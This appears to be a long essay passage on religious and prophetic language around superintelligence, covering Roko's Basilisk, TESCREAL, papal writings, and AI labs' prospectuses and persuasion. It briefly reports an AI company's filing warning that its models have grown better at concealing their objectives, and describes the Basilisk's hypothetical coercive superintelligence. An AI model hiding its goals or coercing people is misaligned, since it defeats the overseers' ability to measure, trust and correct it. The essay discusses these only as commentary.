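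Epstein also discusses Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's online forum LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible. It could do more if it had existed earlier, so it might torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it, to give people today a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea. He later said that the ban was a precaution and that he hadn't accepted the argument.

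The Basilisk supplies the judgement and hell missing from Kurzweil, but Epstein goes too far when he treats it as a larger belief community than Levandowski's church. A few people lost sleep over the argument, but most who repeat it do so because it is strange. The argument is also flawed, because once the machine exists, torturing people can't make it exist any sooner. It would gain nothing by carrying out the threat unless it had some unusual reason to keep threats that nobody had heard it make.

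Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, focuses more on what believers expect technology to do for them than on ritual. In *More Everything Forever* (2025) he describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which holds that if people build AI that shares their aims, it will take care of everything else. He thinks this distracts people from hard political choices, which begin with accepting that energy, space and time are limited.

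In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell reviews the book favourably and compares the lab leaders to the alchemists who took money from the emperor Rudolf II. But he also draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work hard and save, and so helped to start modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that a mistaken hope of immortality may similarly have made engineers willing to build expensive AI models that more sensible people would never have paid for, though he isn't sure that this happened.

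### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They coined the term in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. Cosmists, whose forerunners include Fedorov, want people to spread through the universe and transform it. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Longtermists think the welfare of people in the distant future should count heavily in decisions today, partly because there could be so many of them.

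Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build AGI. Their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the values behind that goal to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Part of the evidence is personal connections, such as the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive among people who want to build AGI. They also argue, independently of the history, that engineers can test a system built for a particular job but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything.

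James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the acronym lumps together people who disagree and resembles a conspiracy theory. The disagreements are large. Altman is trying to build superintelligence, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop him. Many effective altruists spend their money on mosquito nets and do not want to live in a computer. Torres answers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that those who promote AI and those who fear it have common origins.

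That is true of many of them, as the history of the Extropians' mailing list shows. But Catholics and Protestants have common origins too, and you can't infer the Pope's beliefs from Martin Luther's writings. The acronym helps historians trace how ideas and money moved between these groups, but it is much less useful for working out what any one member believes.

The connection with eugenics has similar limits. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed statistical methods partly to promote eugenics, but the methods work and statisticians still use them. American officials sterilised more than 60,000 people for eugenic reasons, usually by force or pressure, while most transhumanists want adults to choose their own enhancements. The history is a good reason to check AI companies for the old prejudices, but evidence that those prejudices persist has to come from what the companies do now.

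Torres makes the religious comparison most directly in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. Eschatology is the study of the last things, such as the end of the world. Torres distinguishes the belief that machines will inevitably replace humanity from the belief that they should. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, seems to hold both. He has said that people should "embrace and prepare for" succession to AI rather than resist it. In 2018 Altman was one of 25 people who had signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve their brains so that someone could digitise them later.

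Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that this is not the choice people face, and he has spent years trying to stop companies from building superintelligence. Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley expects a digital future, but the evidence consists of remarks by prominent people. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he often hears young AI researchers argue that it would be good for AI to replace people. Someone would have to survey them to find out how many agree.

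### Whether the belief rests on faith

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, avoided the problem of defining religion by asking what the believers' reasons were. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, concluded that they had none. A fideist is someone who believes on faith alone. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord developed the argument with Paul Bello in a 2012 book chapter. In outline:

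1. The Singularity is a momentous event that nobody has seen, like a miracle.
2. To believe reasonably in such an event, people need either a sound argument from premises they have good reason to accept or observations that make the event likely.
3. Believers in the Singularity have neither.
4. So they are fideists.

As the chapter acknowledges, the argument doesn't show that the Singularity won't happen. The chapter also points out that religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz considered fideism little more than wishful thinking, and it expresses doubt that anyone should accept it in engineering.

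Even in 2011, it was too strong to call belief in the Singularity a religion. Kurzweil had written a long book with many charts as evidence. The charts don't support his conclusion very well, but offering weak evidence is different from deciding to do without it. Chalmers had set out his premises in 2010 and argued for each of them. His argument wasn't a proof, but few forecasts can be proved.

The third step looks weaker now. Selmer Bringsjord conceded in 1992 that a machine would one day pass Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which, but he didn't say when. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character and found that judges in five-minute conversations picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. More important for Good's argument,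 AI now does a measurable and fast-growing share of AI research.

These observations make the early steps of Good's argument much more likely, but they don't establish the last one. Some estimates of the returns to research still imply an explosion, and others imply a slowdown. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of an intelligence explosion can defend that view with data that didn't exist in 2011. But none of those data are about ageing or uploading, so the Bringsjords' charge still applies fairly well to someone who is sure that an explosion will make people immortal by 2045.

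### What the resemblance can show

An old dream can come true. Alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold, and in 1980 a team that included the chemist Glenn Seaborg made a few thousand atoms of it from bismuth in a particle accelerator. The process cost far more than the gold was worth and owed nothing to the alchemists' theories, but anyone who had ruled out making gold because alchemists believed in it would have been wrong.

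In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci considers the argument that no apocalyptic vision has come true so far, so there seems little reason to believe the latest one. He also gives the believers' reply that they can point to real technical achievements, which the ancient prophets couldn't. The past failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a complete transformation on a fixed date. They matter less for a narrower forecast, such as that AI will soon do most programming, because it belongs with other engineering forecasts, some of which come true.

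If people believe something because they want it to be true, their belief is poor evidence for it. Probability theory shows why:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(she believes, if true) / P(she believes, if false)

Suppose an engineer would come to believe in the Singularity with probability 0.6 if it were coming and 0.2 if it were not. Learning that she believes should triple our odds that it is coming. But if she longs for immortality and would probably believe in either case, both numbers might be 0.6. Her belief would then not be evidence either way, so our odds should stay the same rather than fall. Critics who show that believers have religious motives therefore give us a reason to ignore the believers' confidence and examine their charts instead.

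Defenders also say that believers revise their dates when the evidence changes, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because religious groups do the same. When Christ had not returned by March 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller moved the date to 22 October. A revision counts in believers' favour when they can say which observation caused it and are willing to move the date later as well as earlier. Yudkowsky made a harder revision when he gave up the belief that superintelligence would naturally be kind.

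Many insiders also give probabilities, which prophets rarely did. Gilman (2026) wrote *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* just after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over the danger of superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of the company's safety research, publicly supported Coxon and put the risk of extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Gilman agrees with a critic who thinks the number has no basis. They may be right, and a percentage can make a guess look scientific. But Hubinger's estimate still leaves nearly a nine-in-ten chance that the world doesn't end, a possibility Miller never allowed for.

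Gilman sees the talk in Silicon Valley as a version of what the philosopher Eric Voegelin called immanentizing the eschaton, which means trying to bring about by human effort the final state that Christians expect from God. Voegelin had Marxists and fascists in mind. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with nothing in between. He said this "seems kind of silly to me". Kelly, a Christian, expects technology to improve life slowly and unevenly while creating new problems.

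According to Gilman, the heads of the AI companies see their missions in "literally messianic terms". AP's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* quotes a similar complaint from Max Tegmark, who calls the heads of the four big American AI companies modern-day prophets. He says each of them preaches that AI is so dangerous that he alone must build it.

Amodei has rejected that role. In "Machines of Loving Grace", he wrote that he was often put off by people who talk as if they had to bring about the new world alone, like a prophet leading his people to salvation. He thought it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms", and he didn't want companies to see themselves as shaping the world on their own. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he made the same complaint about people who think about AI's risks in a quasi-religious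 way.

His promises about disease and lifespan are nearly as large as the ones he was criticising. But he discusses what might hold progress back, such as slow experiments and clinical trials, while Revelation contains no such discussion. Whether the lab leaders gain from prophetic language is a separate question from whether they believe it.

Balwit, who works for Amodei, answers the common charge that AI researchers are filling a hole that God left. "They are not building God because they miss Him," she writes. She thinks people have always found meaning in intense work, and that this work happens to raise old questions about what people are and what comes after death. But she admits the charge is partly right, because nobody can think about omniscience and immortality all day without coming closer to religion. She has started to attend churches and synagogues, and she prays, so far without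 any clear answer. Her search is some evidence that AI is not already her religion.

### What the churches say

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, describes scientists and futurists who hope for AGI and warns that some people may turn to AI for the meaning they should seek in God. The note says that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry, and that an AI may be more tempting than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. It also argues that since people make AI and train it on their own writings, those who worship it would be worshipping humanity.

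The note takes the danger of extinction seriously but considers deliberate misuse by people more urgent. It also accuses transhumanists and posthumanists of treating the body as an obstacle. Geraci reads Moravec similarly, but he traces the attitude to Jewish and Christian writings, while the Vatican regards it as a departure from Christianity. Both could be right, since Christians have disagreed about the body from the beginning.

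In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV compares transhumanism and posthumanism to an archipelago, whose islands are distinct but lie in the same sea. The sea stands for their shared assumption that technology should carry people beyond the human condition. This is a more careful way to group the movements than TESCREAL, because it allows for disagreement among them. Like Gebru and Torres, Leo worries that once people see the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they may find it easier to treat some lives as less worthy than others.

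He welcomes technological advances that relieve suffering, but he opposes the promise of a purely technical salvation. He argues that people learn compassion through illness, old age and failure. Christians also hope to become "more than human", but by God's grace.

A believer in longer lives could reply that nobody says this to a child with leukaemia. If curing one disease is good, it is hard to see why curing the next should be wrong, and the encyclical gives no age at which a doctor should stop. Leo argues more convincingly against the idea that a life without limits would be perfect. He suggests that ending all suffering would mean giving up love too, because anyone who loves can be hurt.

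Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside Pope Leo at the presentation of the Pope's encyclical. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish report in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* that Olah acknowledged that companies like his need moral guidance. Leo also writes that it isn't enough for such companies to give AI good values if only a few people decide what those values are, a demand the companies may find harder to accept.

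Other religious groups range from hostile to enthusiastic. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, said that people should never assign human worth or moral agency to any technology. Mormon transhumanists find the idea of humans becoming godlike much less shocking, because their church teaches that people can become like God. The Buddhist temple Kōdaiji in Kyoto has installed a robot called Mindar that gives sermons, and the temple's priests regard it as a form of Kannon, the figure of compassion.

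Geoffrey Hinton thinks religion will be in trouble if people create beings that can think for themselves, because the idea that God made humans in his own image "may go out the window". Leo answers that present AI systems only imitate some functions of intelligence and feel neither joy nor pain. If a future machine felt joy or pain, that answer would no longer hold, and theologians would have to decide whether God could have more than one kind of image.

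## How the language is used to persuade

A forecast can be useful to the person who makes it whether or not it comes true. Leaders of AI labs need engineers to work for them, investors to pay for chips and governments not to stop them, and their claims about superintelligence affect all three groups. Sociologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1990s, mostly in more ordinary technologies.

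### How a promise becomes an obligation

Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, described in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, what usually follows a promise about a new technology. Suppose some engineers say that a new battery could drive a lorry 1,000 miles. The promise wins them a grant, which they use to hire staff. The funder wants something definite in return, so the contract sets 1,000 miles as a target. Rival firms hear about the hiring and start their own projects for fear of being left behind. A few years later, the government is planning charging stations around the battery and newcomers to the industry take it for granted, though nobody has built one yet.

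*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues, 2006) introduced the wider field. It starts from the premise that people act on their expectations of a future technology when they decide what to work on and what to fund. Brown and Michael (2003) had pointed out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its makers can't yet show that it is useful but still need investors' money.

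A promise that spreads this way may still be true, and spreading it can help make it true. Chip companies planned around Moore's law for decades partly because they knew their suppliers and rivals were doing the same, and this planning helped keep chips improving on schedule. This works when the technology is held back by a lack of money and coordinated effort.

If nothing else sustains it, the sequence breaks as soon as somebody checks whether the target was met. In 1982 Japan's government started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason and hold a conversation. This worried officials elsewhere enough that Britain set up the Alvey programme, with a budget of £350 million, and the US Defense Department planned to spend $1 billion on its own version. By 1992 the Japanese engineers had built some clever parallel computers, but they had missed their most ambitious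 goals and hardly anyone wanted the machines. Funders everywhere lost interest. Nik Brown describes similar swings between hype and disappointment in biotechnology.

Today's AI companies have taken on large financial obligations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's share-offering documents and put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can pay only if it grows a great deal more. Meanwhile, its suppliers are building data centres, which look to everyone else like proof that superintelligence is coming. The construction is good evidence that many people with money believe the promise, but they may all be relying on each other.

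The lorry's funder can measure 1,000 miles, but "the singularity" has no agreed threshold, so nobody can hold Altman to it in the same way, and missing a date does him little harm. He has less leeway under the contracts for chips.

### Hiring people for a mission

In *Successful people* (2013), Altman repeated a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, then a Microsoft executive. The saying ranks people who create countries above people who create companies, and ends, "The most successful people create religions." Altman added that the best founders are on a mission to create something closer to a religion, and that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it.

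People often quote a blunter version of Altman's post. Calf Kicker's *Before OpenAI, Sam Altman Argued the Most Powerful Companies Function Like Religions* attributes to him the line that the best way to build a religion is to build a company, but those words aren't in the post. The article also reports the journalist Karen Hao's view that Altman deliberately applied the idea when he founded OpenAI. The post is only a few sentences long and doesn't mention hiring, so how OpenAI recruited its first staff is better evidence.

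Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, told *Wired* in 2016 that other companies had offered him two or three times what he thought he was worth. He turned them down, and said the size of the offers had pushed him towards OpenAI's mission. Ilya Sutskever also said he had refused much larger offers. OpenAI still paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, but its mission let a new non-profit compete for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world.

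OpenAI had promised to share its research with everyone. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. Sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, he wrote, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to defend itself against Musk. It is unusually direct evidence that the founders valued a public ideal partly because it attracted staff. Sutskever hadn't given up on the ideal entirely, since he wrote in the same message that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built.

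Grand language can also discourage recruits. Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* that Huang thinks warnings of an AI apocalypse may persuade students not to become software engineers just when the United States needs more of them. He blamed chief executives, himself included, who think they know everything once they get the job.

### What the companies tell investors

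At Davos in January 2026, Musk called building AI data centres in space "a no-brainer" and said space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that the plan relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". RTÉ's *SpaceX says AI space data centres may not be commercially viable* quotes both statements.

A prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, is a better guide than a podcast interview to what the company is prepared to defend. In the United States, investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement about something important, and the company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Investors who sue over an interview usually have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

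But a warning in a prospectus also protects the company, because an investor who has read it will find it hard to complain later. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, and they don't have to say how likely any of them is. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't judge whether the plans make sense either. A standard notice on the cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the commission has not approved the shares or ruled on the document's accuracy.

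Some of the language is still visionary. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* that SpaceX wants "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars". SpaceX told investors that it had identified the largest market in human history, worth $28.5 trillion by its own estimate. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion.

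SpaceX's estimate of a $22.7 trillion AI market leaves out China and Russia. The rest of the world produces goods and services worth about $95 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers as pay. The AI market would therefore equal nearly half of those workers' wages. Companies would hardly spend that much on AI unless it did a large part of the work that people do now, so the market estimate implies a forecast of superintelligence, or something close to it.

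Phillips (2026) notes in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* that SpaceX also said it wanted to capture the Sun's full energy output, while admitting that this would require technologies that do not yet exist. Such an admission doesn't seem to discourage many people. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Although the filing was cautious about the technology, a shareholder group complained four days after the listing that it had not mentioned the departure of several xAI co-founders after SpaceX bought xAI.

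Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, that it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. In *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, Carpenter (2026) makes fun of the legal prose and quotes a passage in which Anthropic admits that it might notice a significant acceleration in its own progress only after it had happened.

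Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But length is a poor measure of danger. The second-longest section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers that few people consider a threat to humanity.

Amodei's 2024 essay describes AI eliminating most cancer within a decade or so. The founders' letter in the prospectus is also hopeful. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026), the founders say AI will greatly speed up biology, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease, but they give no date. They also tell investors that the public good is "to some degree in tension" with a for-profit company's incentives.

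Anthropic seems to have been bolder about self-improving AI with investors than with the public. It wrote in *When AI builds itself*, an essay for general readers, that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable". Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The two statements are compatible, but only the second indicates how hard the company is trying to achieve it.

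### "Better us than them"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email came out years later in Musk's lawsuit. Altman's argument justifies joining the race to build AI even for someone who would prefer that nobody built it.

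The argument can be right. Suppose a company thinks the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a rival builds superintelligence first and 10 per cent if the company does. If it enters the race with an even chance of winning, the overall danger falls from 20 per cent to 15. But a new competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. If hurrying raises both risks by more than a third, the overall danger rises above 20 per cent, and entering the race has made things worse.

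People who use the argument usually talk about how careful they are and say little about the hurry. They also have to assume that they are safer than their rivals. The founders of every company can sincerely believe this, but they can't all be right.

Anthropic now makes a version of this argument to investors. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic won't slow down alone, because it thinks a slowdown would only help if the rest of the industry joined in. If every company says this, none will slow down, even though each would be telling the truth about what it would do if the others stopped.

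Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock risk factor in which a company's managers consider the collapse of civilisation acceptable for the sake of their noble mission. It ends with "Also, China" as a further justification.

### Arguing for and against regulation

In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". In December 2026 he asked governments to limit how intelligent models may become.

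He may simply have changed his mind as the technology and the politics changed. But he kept saying that AI would be enormously powerful, and that premise can support either policy. One can argue that governments should control superintelligence before it gets out of hand, or that they should leave their own country's companies alone because a hostile country might otherwise get it first. A listener who accepts the forecast still needs a separate argument about what governments should do.

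Companies also have interests on both sides. A large company can gain from strict rules, because a licence that costs $10 million is a nuisance to OpenAI but might put a start-up out of business. Huang's company gains from loose rules.

Companies' positions on a particular bill make it easier to judge what they want. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, saying the federal government should deal with such risks. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own company. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

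Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a softer commitment. Days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. The offer doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until those conditions are met. But it makes such a deal harder for the company to oppose later, which gives governments some leverage.

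### The copyright suits and the digital god

On 29 November 2023 the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Musk on stage about the writers and artists who were suing AI companies for training models on their work. According to the transcript in Techdirt's *Elon Says Copyright/AI Lawsuits Don’t Matter Because ‘Digital God’ Will Arrive*, Musk replied that "by the time these lawsuits are decided we'll have Digital God". Musk said Sorkin could ask Digital God about it then, because the courts wouldn't decide on "a timeframe that's relevant".

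Earlier in the exchange, Sorkin had suggested that AI companies say they don't train on copyrighted material, and Musk called that a lie. As Techdirt points out, the companies openly admit to this training but argue that American law permits it as "fair use", an exception that allows certain uses of protected work without permission. Musk's answer let him avoid the real dispute, which was whether that exception applies.

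His reply depends on the claim that superintelligence would arrive before the judgments, and on the unstated claim that its arrival would make them irrelevant. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A novelist whose book a company copied in 2022 would still have a claim over that copying, and would presumably seek more money if the book had helped the company build the most valuable machine in history.

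Asking the machine wouldn't settle the copyright suits either. It might have a record of every case ever decided, but the suits are partly about who should bear the cost of a new technology, and people disagree about that because they have different interests. Letting the machine judge whether its makers had built it lawfully would also be a problem.

The first claim is easy to check, because courts in several countries have since dealt with some of the suits.

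| Case | Began before Musk spoke? | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Yes | A judge rejected Ross's fair-use defence in February 2025, and Ross appealed |
| Richard Kadrey and other authors v. Meta | Yes | A judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, in London | Yes | Getty lost most of its case in November 2025 |
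| Andrea Bartz and other authors v. Anthropic | No | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in September 2025 |
| The Authors Guild and others v. OpenAI | Yes | Undecided |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | No | Undecided |

The Anthropic case is the strongest evidence against Musk's forecast. Authors sued nine months after he spoke, and the company settled about a year later for roughly $3,000 a book. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, and the settlement covered nearly half a million books. A trial could in theory have cost Anthropic more than $70 billion, a risk the company couldn't ignore even if it expected a digital god.

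Judges had decided several cases before anyone had built a superintelligence. Musk could reply that he meant the last of the lawsuits, but people keep filing new ones, so his prediction would have a very long time to come true. In December 2025, for example, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, including Musk's xAI.

By then Musk's own companies had to treat such disputes as relevant rather than wait for Digital God. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that content from its chatbot Grok might infringe intellectual property, according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets* (2026) reports that the company also expected the legal fights it had inherited from Musk's AI and social media companies to cost $530 million, though not all of that is for copyright.

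### "The Gentle Singularity" as persuasion

Altman is more soothing in his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity". He announces at the start that "the takeoff has started" and immediately adds that it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Throughout the essay, he pairs unsettling claims with reassuring ones. He says that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will get much richer, and that the future is hard to imagine, but living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He mentions the job losses openly, but too briefly to say who will lose their jobs or what they will live on.

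Altman makes the change seem inevitable partly through grammar. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that "the merge happens slowly". This wording doesn't mention anyone building or merging with anything, although Altman runs one of the companies trying to do it. Near the end he calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". People can vote on whether to allow a data centre in their town, but it is harder to see what they could do about a takeoff that has already happened.

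His two main images conflict. He says that humanity is "past the event horizon", but also that progress is "one smooth curve", which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Like Kurzweil's curve, it has no special date. The event horizon suggests that it is too late to turn back, while the smooth curve suggests that nothing sudden will happen. A reader who doesn't think carefully about the two images can believe both.

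Small everyday details make the future Altman describes feel familiar. He writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also says that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water and 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. The electricity figure is believable, since Epoch AI had independently estimated 0.3 watt-hours. But it covers only one chatbot query, so readers can learn very little from it about how superintelligence would affect the electricity supply. In July 2025 OpenAI said that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which at Altman's figure would take a steady 35 megawatts. Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI had announced that January, has a planned capacity of 10,000 megawatts.

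In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who wants faster economic growth, likes much of Altman's essay but reads it as a reply to public fear. Amodei had recently warned of 20 per cent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively. Pethokoukis thinks Altman is creating a "cultural permission structure", because people resist a change less once they feel it is inevitable. He sympathises with the word "gentle", since important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory into the economy. He is less sure about Altman's dates, because he sees no sign of a takeoff in economic statistics or financial markets.

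Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, takes Altman's dates seriously but disputes that the change will be gentle. Altman promises that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people did both in 1000 BCE, so Altman is promising little more than that people will be alive. Altman also says that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz replies that nobody can adapt to decapitation, or to competing with something that does every job better.

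Altman's plan has two steps. Researchers first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term. Companies then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz complains that Altman gives no hint of how to do the first step or how hard it might be. He also thinks the steps conflict, because people who each have their own superintelligence will want different things from it, and somebody would have to decide which of those things count as what everyone really wants. He finds it hard not to read the essay as Altman telling governments "don't regulate me".

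Altman's essay claims that change will be both fast and gentle, and each critic accepts the claim that the other doubts. If change comes slowly, as Pethokoukis expects, Altman's tone is reasonable but his timetable is wrong. If the timetable is roughly right, he needs a much better reason to be calm. He supports the claim about speed by arguing that AI will accelerate AI research and robots will build more robots. He supports the claim about gentleness mainly by pointing to the Industrial Revolution, when people found new jobs because machines couldn't do every job.

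### Whether they believe it

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI model to sell, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg said in a 2011 interview on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, when his company DeepMind was a small, little-known start-up. Such statements make it hard to believe that the lab leaders invented the danger later to advertise their products. They are weaker evidence of what these people think now, when they have fortunes at stake.

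Private messages are useful because the writers didn't expect the public to read them. Altman's email to Musk about Google suggests that he worried about AI in private as well as on his blog. Another document from the lawsuit, Brockman's diary, is less flattering. In a 2017 entry, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context. But someone can want a billion dollars and also believe that superintelligence is coming, and may see it as the best way to make the money.

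In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for six months, and in the same month he incorporated xAI. At the trial in 2026 he testified that AI would be safe only in the hands of people who weren't trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. Axios reports that OpenAI's lawyer suggested Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in control. The lawyer was paid to argue this, but the dates support it. However, Musk had talked about the danger for years before he had a rival company, and his brother told him that such talk was "a buzzkill".

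People's sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe than their words. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In February 2026, according to Nolan, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic made a real sacrifice, but for its views on surveillance and weapons, which a person could hold without believing in superintelligence. None of the lab leaders has yet given up the AI race.

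Critics can explain the warnings without assuming that anyone believes them. A company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Bloomberg notes that people have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made a more political version of the charge in *Noema* in December 2025, arguing that talk of superintelligence makes the people who build it seem like the only ones able to manage it and draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

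When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the charge that warnings about AI are marketing was so familiar that he answered it in advance. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives tone down their language for the press and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Solnit (2026), who is deeply hostile to the industry, reports in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people still called his statement a publicity stunt.

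The State of AI, a commentary site, replied that no bank preparing a huge share sale wants headlines in which a company's own safety researcher says there is no plan. It suggested a simpler explanation, that a laboratory which recruits people who fear extinction will sometimes find that they act on that fear. The prospectus supports this reply. Mowshowitz found that it mentions extinction only briefly and is written to make the company sound as normal as possible. If warnings of doom attracted investors, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasize them in the one document written for investors.

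Still, investors are only one audience, and the same warning may impress a recruit or a senator. The subject of the warning also matters. Customers may conclude that a model is good at programming when Anthropic says it is dangerously good at hacking, but it is hard to imagine who would be attracted by the company's warning that it may become less able to tell whether its models are hiding their objectives. Warnings of the second kind are better evidence of sincerity. But a sincere warning can distract people just as effectively as a cynical one, so O'Sullivan's point about attention still holds.

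Even if most of the lab leaders are sincere, we can infer less about the future from their sincerity than we might hope. Imagine a thousand people who honestly disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive. The most confident will start companies, and investors will give the most money to those who sound surest. After ten years, the surviving founders will all be sincere, but on average they will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

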